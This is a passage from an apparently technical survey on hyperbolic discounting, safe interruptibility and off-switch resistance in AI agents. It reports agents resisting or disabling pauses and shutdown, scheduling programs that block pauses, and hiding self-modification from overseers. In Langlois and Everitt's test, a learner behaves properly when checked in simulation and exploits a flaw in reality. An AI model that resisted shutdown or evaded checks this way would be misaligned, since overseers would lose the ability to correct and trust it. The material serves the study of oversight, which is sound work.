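Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, looked for this behaviour in a working program. Their agent was given the exact rules of its environment, so it didn't have to learn them. It chose its actions by searching through sampled futures. Most of the tests used 10,000 samples reaching up to ten steps ahead.

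At every step, the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or move along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, when it gave 1,000. If the agent went back for a 4, it had to start the path again. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward collected 792, and one that always followed the path collected 33,000. After each step, the researchers compared the agent's action with what it had planned one step earlier.

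With exponential discounting, Lamont and colleagues tried discount factors (γ) from 0.1 to 1.0 and found no broken plans. The agent took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and followed the path when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5, the agent moved erratically between the two, which they attributed to inaccuracies in the search.

They also tested a function that weights a reward at date t by t^(−1.01), which is time-consistent for the same reason as Hutter's date-based weights. The agent took the small reward for about the first 100 steps, then sometimes followed the path, and eventually always followed it. It became more far-sighted with age, as the theory predicts, and again never abandoned a plan.

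Hyperbolic discounting was tested with eleven values of k from 1.0 to 3.0. The agent followed the path when k was below 1.8 and took the small reward when k was above 1.8. At 1.8, it planned at every step to take one more small reward and then set off along the path. It never set off, and all 200 of its actions broke the previous step's plan.

This is a vivid case of procrastination, but it appeared in only one of eleven settings in one small environment, which is little evidence of how common such behaviour would be. The planning search may also have contributed. With values calculated exactly over the same ten steps, an agent with k = 1.8 should set off at once, since that is worth about 101 and waiting one step is worth about 90 (own illustration). An exact planner would start to put off the path only when k is above about 8. The discount function makes endless delay possible, but approximations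 in the planning probably determined in which settings it appeared in this test.

The environment contained no pauses, and nobody had trained the agent to discount in this way. Learning agents can also discount hyperbolically. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) proposes a deep reinforcement learning agent, which uses a large neural network and approximates hyperbolic discounting with standard learning methods.

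### What an overseer can infer from an agreement

If a naive agent agrees to a pause in advance, the overseer learns how the agent ranks its options that far ahead. In the Tuesday example, agreement on Monday shows that k is at most 7, but the agent will comply on Tuesday only if k is at most 0.875. Agreement on Sunday reveals nothing about k. Checking the agent for deception wouldn't help, because it does intend to comply when it agrees. Reading its plans wouldn't help either, since at k = 1.8 in the experiment they were wrong at every step.

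A refusal on Monday is a more reliable guide to Tuesday's behavior than an agreement, because a refusal means that k is above 7, and such an agent will also resist on Tuesday. When the agent has to give up some reward before it gains anything from resisting, an agreement is more reliable. An agent that thinks resistance isn't worth the loss on Monday will think the same on Tuesday, but one that plans to resist may not do so.

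Trial pauses give better evidence if they begin without notice and at the point in the work where a real pause would come. The agent in the first table, which can resist by spoiling 30% of its work, would accept a ten-step trial pause 50 steps before its reward but resist the same pause only 10 steps before the reward. An overseer who ran every trial just after a reward could see the agent comply each time and still meet resistance to a later pause closer to the next reward.

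An overseer may know that an agent behaves inconsistently over time without knowing whether the agent expects to. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows that adding an option can reveal whether it does. If the added option goes unused, it can still make a naive person finish a task later, but it never delays a sophisticated person and has no effect on a time-consistent one.

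An overseer can use a pause to test for this. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and no other discounting can hand in a draft on Monday for a reward of 5 or finished work on Tuesday for 8. On Monday the 8 counts as only 4, so the agent hands in the draft. Now suppose the overseer adds the option to accept a pause on Tuesday and hand in better work on Wednesday for 13. On Monday the 13 counts as 6.5, so the naive agent holds back the draft and plans to accept the pause. On Tuesday the 13 still counts as 6.5, but the agent can have 8 immediately, so it refuses the pause. The offer has delayed the work by a day even though the agent never took it up. To run the test, the overseer has to see the same agent, or a copy of it, choose both with and without the offer.

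It is harder to infer what a naive hyperbolic discounter wants from its behaviour than it is for an exponential discounter. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents that don't discount exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its actions, generally can't recover enough about the rewards to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. An overseer could therefore learn to predict when such an agent will resist pauses without finding out what it is trying to achieve.

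All of this assumes that the agent stays naive. An agent that kept a record of its plans could notice that it agrees to pauses on Mondays and resists them on Tuesdays. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider people who know they will be biased towards the present but underestimate how much. They prove that any degree of naivety, however slight, leads to severe procrastination in some situations. Their results assume that the person never fully learns from experience, or at least keeps underestimating the bias in each new case.

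## Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters and commitment devices

In the Tuesday example with k = 1, a sophisticated agent would resist the pause on Tuesday, as a naive one would. But on Monday it still prefers to accept the pause, foresees that it would resist, and can influence what happens on Tuesday.

Strotz described two strategies for a person in this position. Under precommitment, the person removes later options or attaches a penalty to them. Under consistent planning, the person picks the best plan that they would actually follow. Robert Pollak developed consistent planning further in 1968, pointing out that people may be unable to reach some otherwise feasible outcomes because their future selves would not follow the plans that lead to them.

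### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter model consistent planning as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step and values rewards using the agent's discount weights at that step. If the game has a last step, one can solve it backwards by finding the last player's best action, then the best action for the player before it given that choice, and so on back to the first.

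In their example, the first player gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps one, two and three. It can take a reward of 4 and end the game, which is worth 8 to it. It can also take 1 and continue, in which case the second player chooses between an immediate 3 and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at step three. The first player would prefer the second player to choose the 1 and then the 3, which would make continuing worth 9. But the second player gives weights of 3 and 1 to steps two and three, so it values the immediate 3 at 9 and the alternative at only 6. It therefore takes the 3, which makes continuing worth only 5 to the first player. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4, while a naive agent continues because it expects 9.

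The solution is an equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing only its own action, whatever has happened before. An agent that might run forever has no last step to work backward from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of its remaining rewards shrinks to zero over time.

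Their proof cuts the game off after some number of steps, sets all later rewards to zero and solves the shortened game backwards from the last step. It then repeats this with later and later cut-offs. Some sequence of the resulting solutions always agrees on more and more of the early steps, and so approaches a single policy. No player can gain by departing from that policy, because the rewards beyond the cut-off matter less and less as the cut-off moves later.

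A sophisticated agent can have more than one equilibrium. The earlier agent that looks only one step ahead never collects its growing reward if it is naive. If it is sophisticated, it has two equilibria. In one it would collect at any odd-numbered step, and in the other at any even-numbered step. It waits if it expects to collect the larger reward at the next step, and otherwise collects now because it sees nothing to gain by waiting. It therefore gets 1/2 at the first step in the first equilibrium and 2/3 at the second step in the other.

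Lattimore and Hutter note that the first player could choose the better equilibrium because it moves first. But they find surprisingly little theory on how players would settle on an equilibrium, and they count this as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting. Without such a theory, an overseer who knows an agent's discount function and its sophistication may still not be able to predict when it will act.

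### Binding Tuesday's self

Without a commitment device, the sophisticated agent in the Tuesday example expects to resist the pause. On Monday, it values resisting at 8 and accepting the pause at 10, so it would give up as much as 2 units of Monday's reward for a device that makes resistance impossible, such as an off-switch that it can't tamper with. If the device instead reduced Wednesday's reward for the finished work, the agent would accept a loss of as much as 6 of the 30 units, because the remaining 24 would also be worth 8 on Monday.

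The commitment device doesn't have to make resisting impossible. On Tuesday the agent prefers resisting by a margin of 1, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 that day, or slightly more than 2 on Wednesday, would deter it. On Monday the agent would willingly agree to such a penalty, since it expects never to incur it.

Hyperbolic discounters would give up something for this device only if their k is between 0.875 and 7, the range in which they would otherwise change their minds. The most they would give up falls from about 2.4 to zero as k rises across that range.

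An overseer should offer the device early, because on Tuesday the agent would give up as much as 1 to remove it. Strotz opens his paper with Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz expects people to regret their commitments later, at least for a moment, because otherwise the commitments would have had no purpose. So if the agent asks for release on Tuesday, that doesn't prove it was wrong to bind itself on Monday.

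Pausing the agent on Monday instead would have the same effect. The agent would still finish on Wednesday, and it would have no pause to resist on Tuesday. A naive agent is indifferent between the two dates because it expects to accept the pause on either. A sophisticated agent would give up as much as 2 to have the pause on Monday.

Commitment works against the overseer in the reversed example, where the agent must give up 16 on Tuesday to save a result worth 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the agent values resisting at +2, but on Tuesday it would value resisting at −1 and let the pause go ahead. A sophisticated agent would therefore give up to 2 on Monday to make its resistance automatic, for instance by scheduling a program that blocks the pause regardless of what the agent prefers on Tuesday.

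| | Delaying pause, where resisting spoils the work | Forfeiting pause, where the agent must pay first |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's preference | Accept (10 against 8) | Resist (+2) |
| Tuesday's choice without a device | Resist (16 against 15) | Accept (−1 for resisting) |
| Device worth up to 2 on Monday | One that prevents resistance | One that makes resistance automatic |
| Effect on the overseer | Helps | Thwarts |

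Preparing to resist is stronger evidence that an agent will resist if the agent is sophisticated than if it is naive. A naive agent might prepare and then not resist, but a sophisticated one would prepare only if the preparations would bind it. If an overseer discovered the scheduled program on Tuesday, however, the agent would want it cancelled too, and by then would give up as much as 1 to cancel it.

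A firm off-switch would defeat the scheduled program too, so an agent that could install such a program might oppose the switch. If the agent must choose between the two devices on Monday, without knowing which kind of pause is coming, the switch is worth 2p to it and the program 2(1 − p), where p is the chance of the delaying pause. It therefore prefers the switch only if p is above one half. An agent that cannot automate its resistance loses nothing by accepting the switch, because it wouldn't resist the forfeiting pause anyway.

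Strotz was surprised by how little people use commitment. His examples of commitment included savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which lost him interest. He thought people commit so little because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

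The same consideration makes a firm off-switch less valuable to the agent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Wednesday will be too late, so that accepting the pause destroys the whole reward. Being bound is then worth 9 on Monday instead of 10, and the agent would give up at most 1 for the device. If the chance is 20%, it would give up nothing. An overseer could make the device more attractive by adding an exception for pauses that would destroy the work, provided the agent can't invoke the exception falsely.

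### Acting sooner than a naive agent

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated person never does a one-off task later than a naive person with the same preferences. Both feel the same temptation today, but the sophisticated person expects to be tempted later too, and so sees less benefit in waiting. This reduces procrastination when the task's costs come before its rewards, but it worsens people's tendency to act too soon when the rewards come first.

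The earlier four-day pause shows the benefit. The agent must accept a pause on one of four days and loses 3, 5, 8 or 13 depending on the day. With β = 0.5 and no other discounting, the naive agent waits until the last day and loses 13. A sophisticated agent works backwards:

- On the third day it would wait, because a loss of 13 on the next day counts as only 6.5, which is less than 8.
- On the second day it therefore knows that waiting means losing 13. That counts as 6.5, so it accepts the pause and loses 5.
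- On the first day it knows that it will accept the pause on the second. The loss of 5 counts as 2.5, which is less than 3, so it waits.

The sophisticated agent loses 5, only 2 more than a time-consistent agent would. It doesn't need a commitment device to avoid the worst outcome.

A naive agent could reach the same policy by reasoning in rounds. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, start with any policy for when to stop an activity and find the best action at each moment, assuming all later selves follow that policy. They then repeat this step with each new policy. Under certain conditions, the process settles on an equilibrium, which can depend on the starting policy.

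In the four-day example, the naive policy is to wait on each of the first three days. The best response to this policy is to accept the pause on the first or second day, since waiting would lead to a loss of 13. The best response to that policy is to wait on the first day and accept on the second. A third round changes nothing, so the agent becomes sophisticated after two rounds.

Less procrastination can be bad for an overseer. The earlier naive agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 never disabled its off-switch, although giving up 16b once would have spared it a loss of b at every later step. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would rather disable the switch in 21 steps than do it now, but it would not wait 22. In equilibrium, it disables the switch within 21 steps of first getting the chance. There are 22 such equilibria, which differ only in when the agent acts.

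O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate haste with a person who has a coupon for one film over four Saturdays. The films are again worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, but this time the reward is immediate. A time-consistent person waits for the best film, and a naive person settles for the third. A sophisticated person goes to the first film, which is the worst. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would expect only 8 from waiting. They would discount that to 4 and take the 5 instead. Because they foresee this on the first Saturday, they take the 3.

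The same thing can happen when an agent can block only one pause. Suppose the overseer plans a pause on each of four days, and the agent would lose rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. A time-consistent agent blocks the fourth pause and a naive agent blocks the third. The sophisticated agent blocks the first, which matters least, and then cannot resist the rest. An overseer who saw it resist such a minor pause might wrongly conclude that it would resist the later ones even more strongly.

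Even a slight present bias can be very harmful in such cases. Suppose the overseer plans 50 pauses, each of which would destroy a reward 10% larger than the one before, and β is 0.9. The next reward always counts as 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the present one. The sophisticated agent therefore blocks the first pause and saves a reward of 1. The naive agent waits until the 49th and saves 97, close to the maximum of 107. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, in general, a small bias can severely harm only sophisticated people when rewards come first and only naive people when costs come first.

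Foresight can also lead someone to do an unpleasant task earlier than a time-consistent person would. In another of their examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and will miss that day's sport on television. Saturday is best in the long run, but the sophisticated student knows that on Saturday they would put the work off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday. An agent that has to schedule its own pause might likewise choose an inconveniently early date.

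### Evidence that people want commitment

Economists often treat demand for commitment devices as evidence that a person is both time-inconsistent and aware of it, because a time-consistent person doesn't need such a device and a naive person doesn't expect to need one. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) looked for this demand among clients of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao.

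They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients, asking them to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. A month later, they offered a new savings account to 710 randomly chosen clients. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The only exceptions were for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and nobody used them in the first six months.

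Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. Most set a date as their goal, and 62 set an amount. Ashraf and colleagues suspect that an amount goal binds more strongly, since clients who stop saving before reaching it can't withdraw what they have deposited. Women whose survey answers showed less patience about the near future than about the distant future were more likely to open an account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant.

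After twelve months, average savings in the group offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to the control group, or 81 percentage points of the original balance. This average includes the clients who declined the account.

The link with the survey answers is important because people can also give such answers out of carelessness or uncertainty about the future, and neither would lead anyone to lock up their savings. The study is good evidence that some people understand their own inconsistency and act on it. It is weaker evidence of how many do, since the other 72% could be consistent, naive or uninterested in this account.

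An overseer could run a similar test a few days before a pause that would delay an agent's reward, by offering the agent an off-switch it could not later resist in return for a small sacrifice. Acceptance would suggest that the agent expects to change its mind, although an agent that wanted to appear cooperative might also accept. A refusal would reveal little, because naive agents, consistent agents and agents that prefer to resist from the start would all refuse.

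### Rewriting the discount function

A person can bind their later choices but can't easily change how they discount future rewards. Strotz thought that upbringing sometimes replaces a child's steep discounting with consistent discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an AI that could change its own discounting, and they knew of no earlier model of such an agent.

Their agent starts with the weights 1/(1+t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. It then replaces them with

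1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. A reward due five periods after the change has a weight of 1/6 at the start. Two periods later, it is three periods away and m is 2, so its weight is still 1/6. Every date keeps the weight that it had when the agent made the change, and the agent therefore keeps to its plans.

If the agent makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday it values the spoiled work at 16/2 = 8 and the good work at 30/3 = 10, so it accepts the pause without outside restraint. In the reversed example, the same change would make it carry out its resistance. Like a commitment device, rewriting enforces whatever the agent prefers that day. An agent that waited until Tuesday to rewrite itself would resist the delaying pause, so an overseer would want to know what the agent preferred when it made the change.

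Miller and Yampolskiy present this partly as a disagreement with Omohundro, who expects AIs to protect their utility functions, the formulas that represent their goals, because a changed agent would usually do less to achieve its present goals. Omohundro allows some exceptions, such as an AI that might give itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail so that others have no reason to threaten it. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this to an agent's later selves, which are in some sense other agents, and whose behaviour the agent could improve by changing its own preferences.

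They also object to the assumption, which they attribute to Omohundro and other theorists, that an advanced AI will have consistent preferences because it will be rational or make itself rational. In economics, a rational agent has complete and orderly preferences at each moment and acts on them, but those preferences can change from one day to the next.

On self-modification, the two sides are closer than they first appear. An agent that left the formula 1/(1+t) alone would keep changing the weight it gives to each date, because t counts from the present. To preserve what it wants for Tuesday and Wednesday, it has to change the formula. The disagreement is then mainly about whether it will do so, and Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why it might not, at least at first:

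1. Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
2. It may dislike changing itself, or be unable to remove the inconsistency without giving up other goals.
3. It may find another way to control its later choices.
4. It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it.
5. It may have something more urgent to do, as in the example of the expanding universe.
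6. It may have no reliable measure of elapsed time, because under relativity that depends on speed and gravity.

If an agent used to agree to pauses on Monday and resist them on Tuesday, but no longer changes its mind, an overseer might infer that it can rewrite itself. To hide this ability, the agent would have to keep changing its mind. Designers who block self-modification to keep an agent's goals safe would also prevent it from removing this inconsistency, and it might turn to commitment devices instead.

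Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent might also take drastic steps to control its later choices, such as reducing its later self's intelligence, resources or access to information. The weakened self would know that a more capable self had made the plan, and might follow it to avoid making a worse decision alone. Miller and Yampolskiy admit that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the earlier self can't foresee the situations the later one will face. Strotz thought this same uncertainty made commitment rare.

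Even without relativity, a pause can make elapsed time hard to measure. Suppose the agent rewrites itself, works for 10 steps, stops for 90 and resumes. If m follows the calendar, it is now 100, and the agent keeps to its plan. If m counts only the agent's own steps, it is still 10, and a further step of delay removes 1/12 of an immediate reward's value instead of 1/102. The agent is then less patient than it had planned to be on that date, so the pause would bring back the inconsistency that the agent had tried to remove.

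With a calendar count, a single delay matters less to the rewritten agent as it ages (own illustration). If a pause delays a reward that is T steps away by d steps, the reward loses a fraction d/(1 + T + d + m) of its value, and this fraction shrinks as m grows. The table shows the effect of a ten-step pause on an immediate reward. The last column assumes instead that the pause destroys the next ten rewards of r, and gives the loss in units of a current reward.

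| Steps since the change | Share of an immediate reward lost to the delay | Loss if the pause destroys ten rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 2.9r |
| 10 | 48% | 7.4r |
| 100 | 9% | 9.6r |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.96r |

Suppose the agent can resist only by spoiling 30% of its work. Once 23 steps have passed since the change, it accepts every ten-step pause that delays the reward, however close the reward is. But, like Hutter's ageing agent, it would also give up more and more to prevent a pause that destroys rewards.

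### Discounting as an unknown risk

An agent that discounts future rewards because it might not survive to collect them may not need to rewrite itself. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the size of this risk can produce hyperbolic discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* explains the argument and applies it to learning agents.

Let s(t) be the chance that the agent survives for t steps. If the agent cares only about expected reward, a reward r received after t steps is worth s(t)·r to it. If it knows it faces a constant risk, or hazard rate, λ, then s(t) = e^(−λt), so it discounts exponentially with γ = e^(−λ).

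Now suppose the agent doesn't know λ. It thinks that low values are more likely than high ones, and its beliefs follow the exponential distribution p(λ) = (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k. To find its overall chance of survival, it averages e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

s(t) = ∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero up. This is the hyperbolic discount function. The curve flattens at long delays because an agent that is still running after a long time probably faces a low risk. Other beliefs give other curves. If the agent thinks that every λ between 0 and k is equally likely, for example, the discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

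The paper tests this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path number i has i² steps and a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but are more dangerous. The environment draws a new hidden hazard rate for each attempt, with a mean of 0.05. An agent that discounted hyperbolically with the matching k estimated the paths' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential discounter. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.493 when k was twice the correct value and to 0.814 when it was half.

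Pathworld shows that hyperbolic discounting can be a sensible response to an unknown risk at the moment of choice. But its agents choose only once, so they cannot reconsider. An agent that can reconsider later also has new information about the risk, because it has survived so far.

Suppose the agent has survived m steps. Its chance of surviving another t is the chance of surviving m + t steps divided by the chance of surviving m:

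s(m + t) / s(m) = (1 + km) / (1 + k(t + m))

With k = 1, this is (1 + m)/(1 + t + m), which is Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten function multiplied by 1 + m (own illustration). The multiplier is the same for every future reward, so the agent is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. It has the same preferences as an agent that rewrote its discount function at the start, but it has changed only its estimate of the risk, which falls from k to k/(1 + km) as it survives.

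On Monday, the agent in the Tuesday example values the good work at 10 and the spoiled work at 8. By Tuesday it has survived a day, so it puts its chance of surviving another at 2/3 instead of 1/2. It now values the good work at 20 and the spoiled work at 16, so it accepts the pause as planned. On this interpretation, the naive agent changes its mind because it assesses the risk on Tuesday as if it had learned nothing from surviving Monday.

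An agent that updates in this way has no use for a commitment device, so its interest in one would be evidence against this explanation of its discounting. It can still become impatient again if it faces a new risk. Suppose it resumes after a pause under different overseers and believes its past survival is no evidence about the danger it now faces. Its m then resets to zero, and it would resist delays it had planned to accept.

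An overseer can influence such an agent by changing its beliefs, which wouldn't work on an agent that simply cares less about later rewards. Evidence that nothing can end its work while it is switched off would remove its reason to resist a delaying pause. If it fears that pauses themselves may become permanent, a record of reliable restarts would help. If it starts by considering every probability of a permanent stop equally likely, then after n pauses that all ended, it would put the chance that the next one is permanent at 1/(n + 2). That is 50% before the first pause, 10% after eight and 1% after 98.

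## Reinforcement learners that are interrupted during training

The agents discussed so far had beliefs about the pause. A reinforcement learner starts without any and estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow. If an overseer interrupts it during training, some of those estimates can fall, and the agent may learn to avoid being interrupted. Two learners with the same discount factor can differ in whether they learn to do this, because their algorithms use the interrupted steps differently.

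### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside to keep it dry, so the robot earns nothing. If we ignore the step it takes to go out, carrying is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, which the person did not intend.

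The first part of their solution is to make an interruption look like the agent's own decision. The overseer leaves the agent's observations alone and temporarily replaces its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one imposed on it (stop moving, say, or step back from the cliff), then the agent takes action a with probability

θI · π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) · π(a)

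Here I is 1 if the current situation calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't, though it can also take values in between. θ is the chance that the agent obeys when someone presses the button.

The second part defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy π approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This has to hold for any imposed policy and any rule about when to interrupt, for some choice of θ that rises towards 1 as training goes on. The agent should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

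θ has to stay below 1 during learning because the agent must keep trying every action in every state. If the overseer always took over in some state, the agent would never find out what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong give one schedule in which, at the nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n and escapes the interruption with probability 1/√n. Both happen together with probability 1/n, or 1% at the hundredth visit. These probabilities add up without limit, so the agent never stops trying things. If the chance of escape fell as 1/n instead, the expected number of such tries would be finite.

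### Two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward r just received plus a discounted estimate of the reward to come from the next state, s′.

| Algorithm | Target for Q(s, a) | Next action a′ used in the target |
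|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest estimate |
| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | The one the agent actually takes next |
| Safe-Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | One drawn from the agent's own policy |

Q-learning is off-policy, which means that it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including the interruptions.

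Orseau and Armstrong show that this matters with a two-state environment. In s1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 (action b) or move to s2 for a reward of 1 (action a). In s2, action a gives 1 again and action b gives 0. When the agent is in s2, an interruption forces it to take b with probability θ.

With γ = 0.5, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 if nobody interrupts the agent. Staying in s1 gives 0.9 at every step, which is worth 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, an agent that always tries to take a gets 1 now, at most 0.5 on average at the next step, and at most 1 at each step after that, so its value is at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. It would do better to stay in s1, where the overseer never interrupts it.

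Suppose that both learners start with the correct values for an uninterrupted world, that θ = 0.5, and that the forced action returns the agent to s1. The agent takes action a in s1, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in s2, where the overseer forces it to take action b.

- The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. It uses the value of action a in s2, although the agent didn't get to take it.
- The Sarsa target uses the forced action, which is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. When no interruption comes, the target is 2, so the average is 1.75.

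The target for staying in s1 is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The Q-learner therefore still prefers to move to s2, while the Sarsa learner begins to prefer s1. Q-learning still uses the interrupted step to learn that b is a poor action in s2, but it calculates its estimates as if the agent will never choose a poor action.

Safe-Sarsa fixes the problem by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, so the forced action never enters the target. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. The proofs assume a finite number of states that are all reachable from one another, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed.

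In the same environment, if the overseer interrupts every time (θ = 1), the Q-learner never takes a in s2, so it never learns that action's value and keeps its initial estimate. If that estimate is 0, moving to s2 looks worse than staying in s1, and the Q-learner avoids interruption as Sarsa does (own illustration). With an initial estimate of 2, it would move to s2.

This requirement conflicts with at least one definition of interruptibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it for AI agents as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through a mechanism the agent can't tamper with. A button that fails one time in ten during training doesn't meet that standard. An overseer who needs every press to work has to let the agent learn about those states in some other way, for instance in a simulator.

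### The same interruption at different discount factors

How high γ must be before the Sarsa learner avoids s2 depends on what action a does there. Suppose again that a forced b returns the agent to s1. If a keeps the agent in s2, always trying to take a is worth 1/((1 − γ)(1 + γθ)) and staying in s1 is worth 0.9/(1 − γ), so the learner avoids s2 when γθ is above 1/9. If a returns the agent to s1 instead, the learner avoids s2 when γθ is above 0.1(1 + γ).

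| Chance of interruption in s2 (θ) | Sarsa avoids s2 if a keeps it there | Sarsa avoids s2 if a returns it to s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | Never |
| 0.2 | γ above 0.56 | Never |
| 0.3 | γ above 0.37 | γ above 0.5 |
| 0.5 | γ above 0.22 | γ above 0.25 |
| Close to 1 | γ above 0.11 | γ above 0.11 |

A short-sighted Sarsa learner takes a reward of 1 over one of 0.9 because it gives little weight to the interruption that may follow. A more far-sighted one gives up the extra 0.1 to avoid the interruption. The Q-learner values moving to s2 exactly 0.1 more than staying, whatever the discount factor, so it never learns to avoid s2.

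With γ = θ = 0.5, this reduces the Q-learner's actual discounted reward from a possible 1.8 to 1.6 or 1.67, depending on where a leads.

### Which algorithms learn to disable the switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested this with neural networks instead of tables. The agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. The direct path crosses a tile where, half the time, the agent is interrupted and held until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button. An interrupted agent never gets the 50, so the interruption is closer to a shutdown than to a pause that only delays the reward.

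Both agents in the test used a discount factor of 0.99. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate variant of Q-learning, did not, but this depended on two details of the programming. First, Rainbow had to update its estimate for the action the agent was forced to take. If it had updated the estimate for the action it proposed, it would have learned that trying to walk forward from the interruption tile doesn't move it, and it would have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

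Second, Leike and colleagues switched off n-step returns, a standard feature in which the target adds up several actual rewards before using an estimate, and so can include forced steps. In the two-state example, a two-step target for moving to s2 is 2 without an interruption and 1.5 with one. The average is 1.75, the same as Sarsa's and lower than the 1.9 for staying.

Whether a learner accounts for interference depends on the objective that its algorithm satisfies in the long run. If the algorithm's equations use only the agent's intended actions, the solution is the best policy for a world without interference, but if it looks for whichever policy earns the most reward in practice, the solution takes the interference into account. Leike and colleagues described the difference as one between on-policy and off-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois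 and Everitt, 2021) shows that this doesn't fully explain it, because the paper's Virtual Sarsa, which corresponds to Safe-Sarsa, is on-policy and still learns as if nobody interfered.

Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, regardless of which step earned it. In the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues, Langlois and Everitt found that evolution strategies and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone. Some Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate.

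Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safe. A2C and evolution strategies are both policy-search methods, and neither was safe without modification. A change like the one made to Sarsa might still make them safe, but no equally simple change is obvious for evolution strategies, because they don't use information about individual steps.

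Another of Langlois and Everitt's tests shows that a pure reward maximiser can learn to evade a supervisor's check. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and can either complete it properly or exploit a flaw for one extra unit of reward. If it chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulator, and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves properly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent preferable because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

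Ignoring interference also has a drawback, because an agent that doesn't foresee an overseer overriding its actions won't foresee damage to itself either, unless the designer records the two differently. In a companion test, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random and it struggles to reach its goal. The algorithms that left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, and the ones that disabled the switch did not.

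### A learner for every computable environment

Tables of states and actions only work in small, well-behaved environments. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also consider an agent, devised by Lattimore and Hutter, that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent itself. The agent goes through a list of all such environments, finds the first one that fits everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for it. Occasionally it explores at random for about log t steps, where t is its age in steps.

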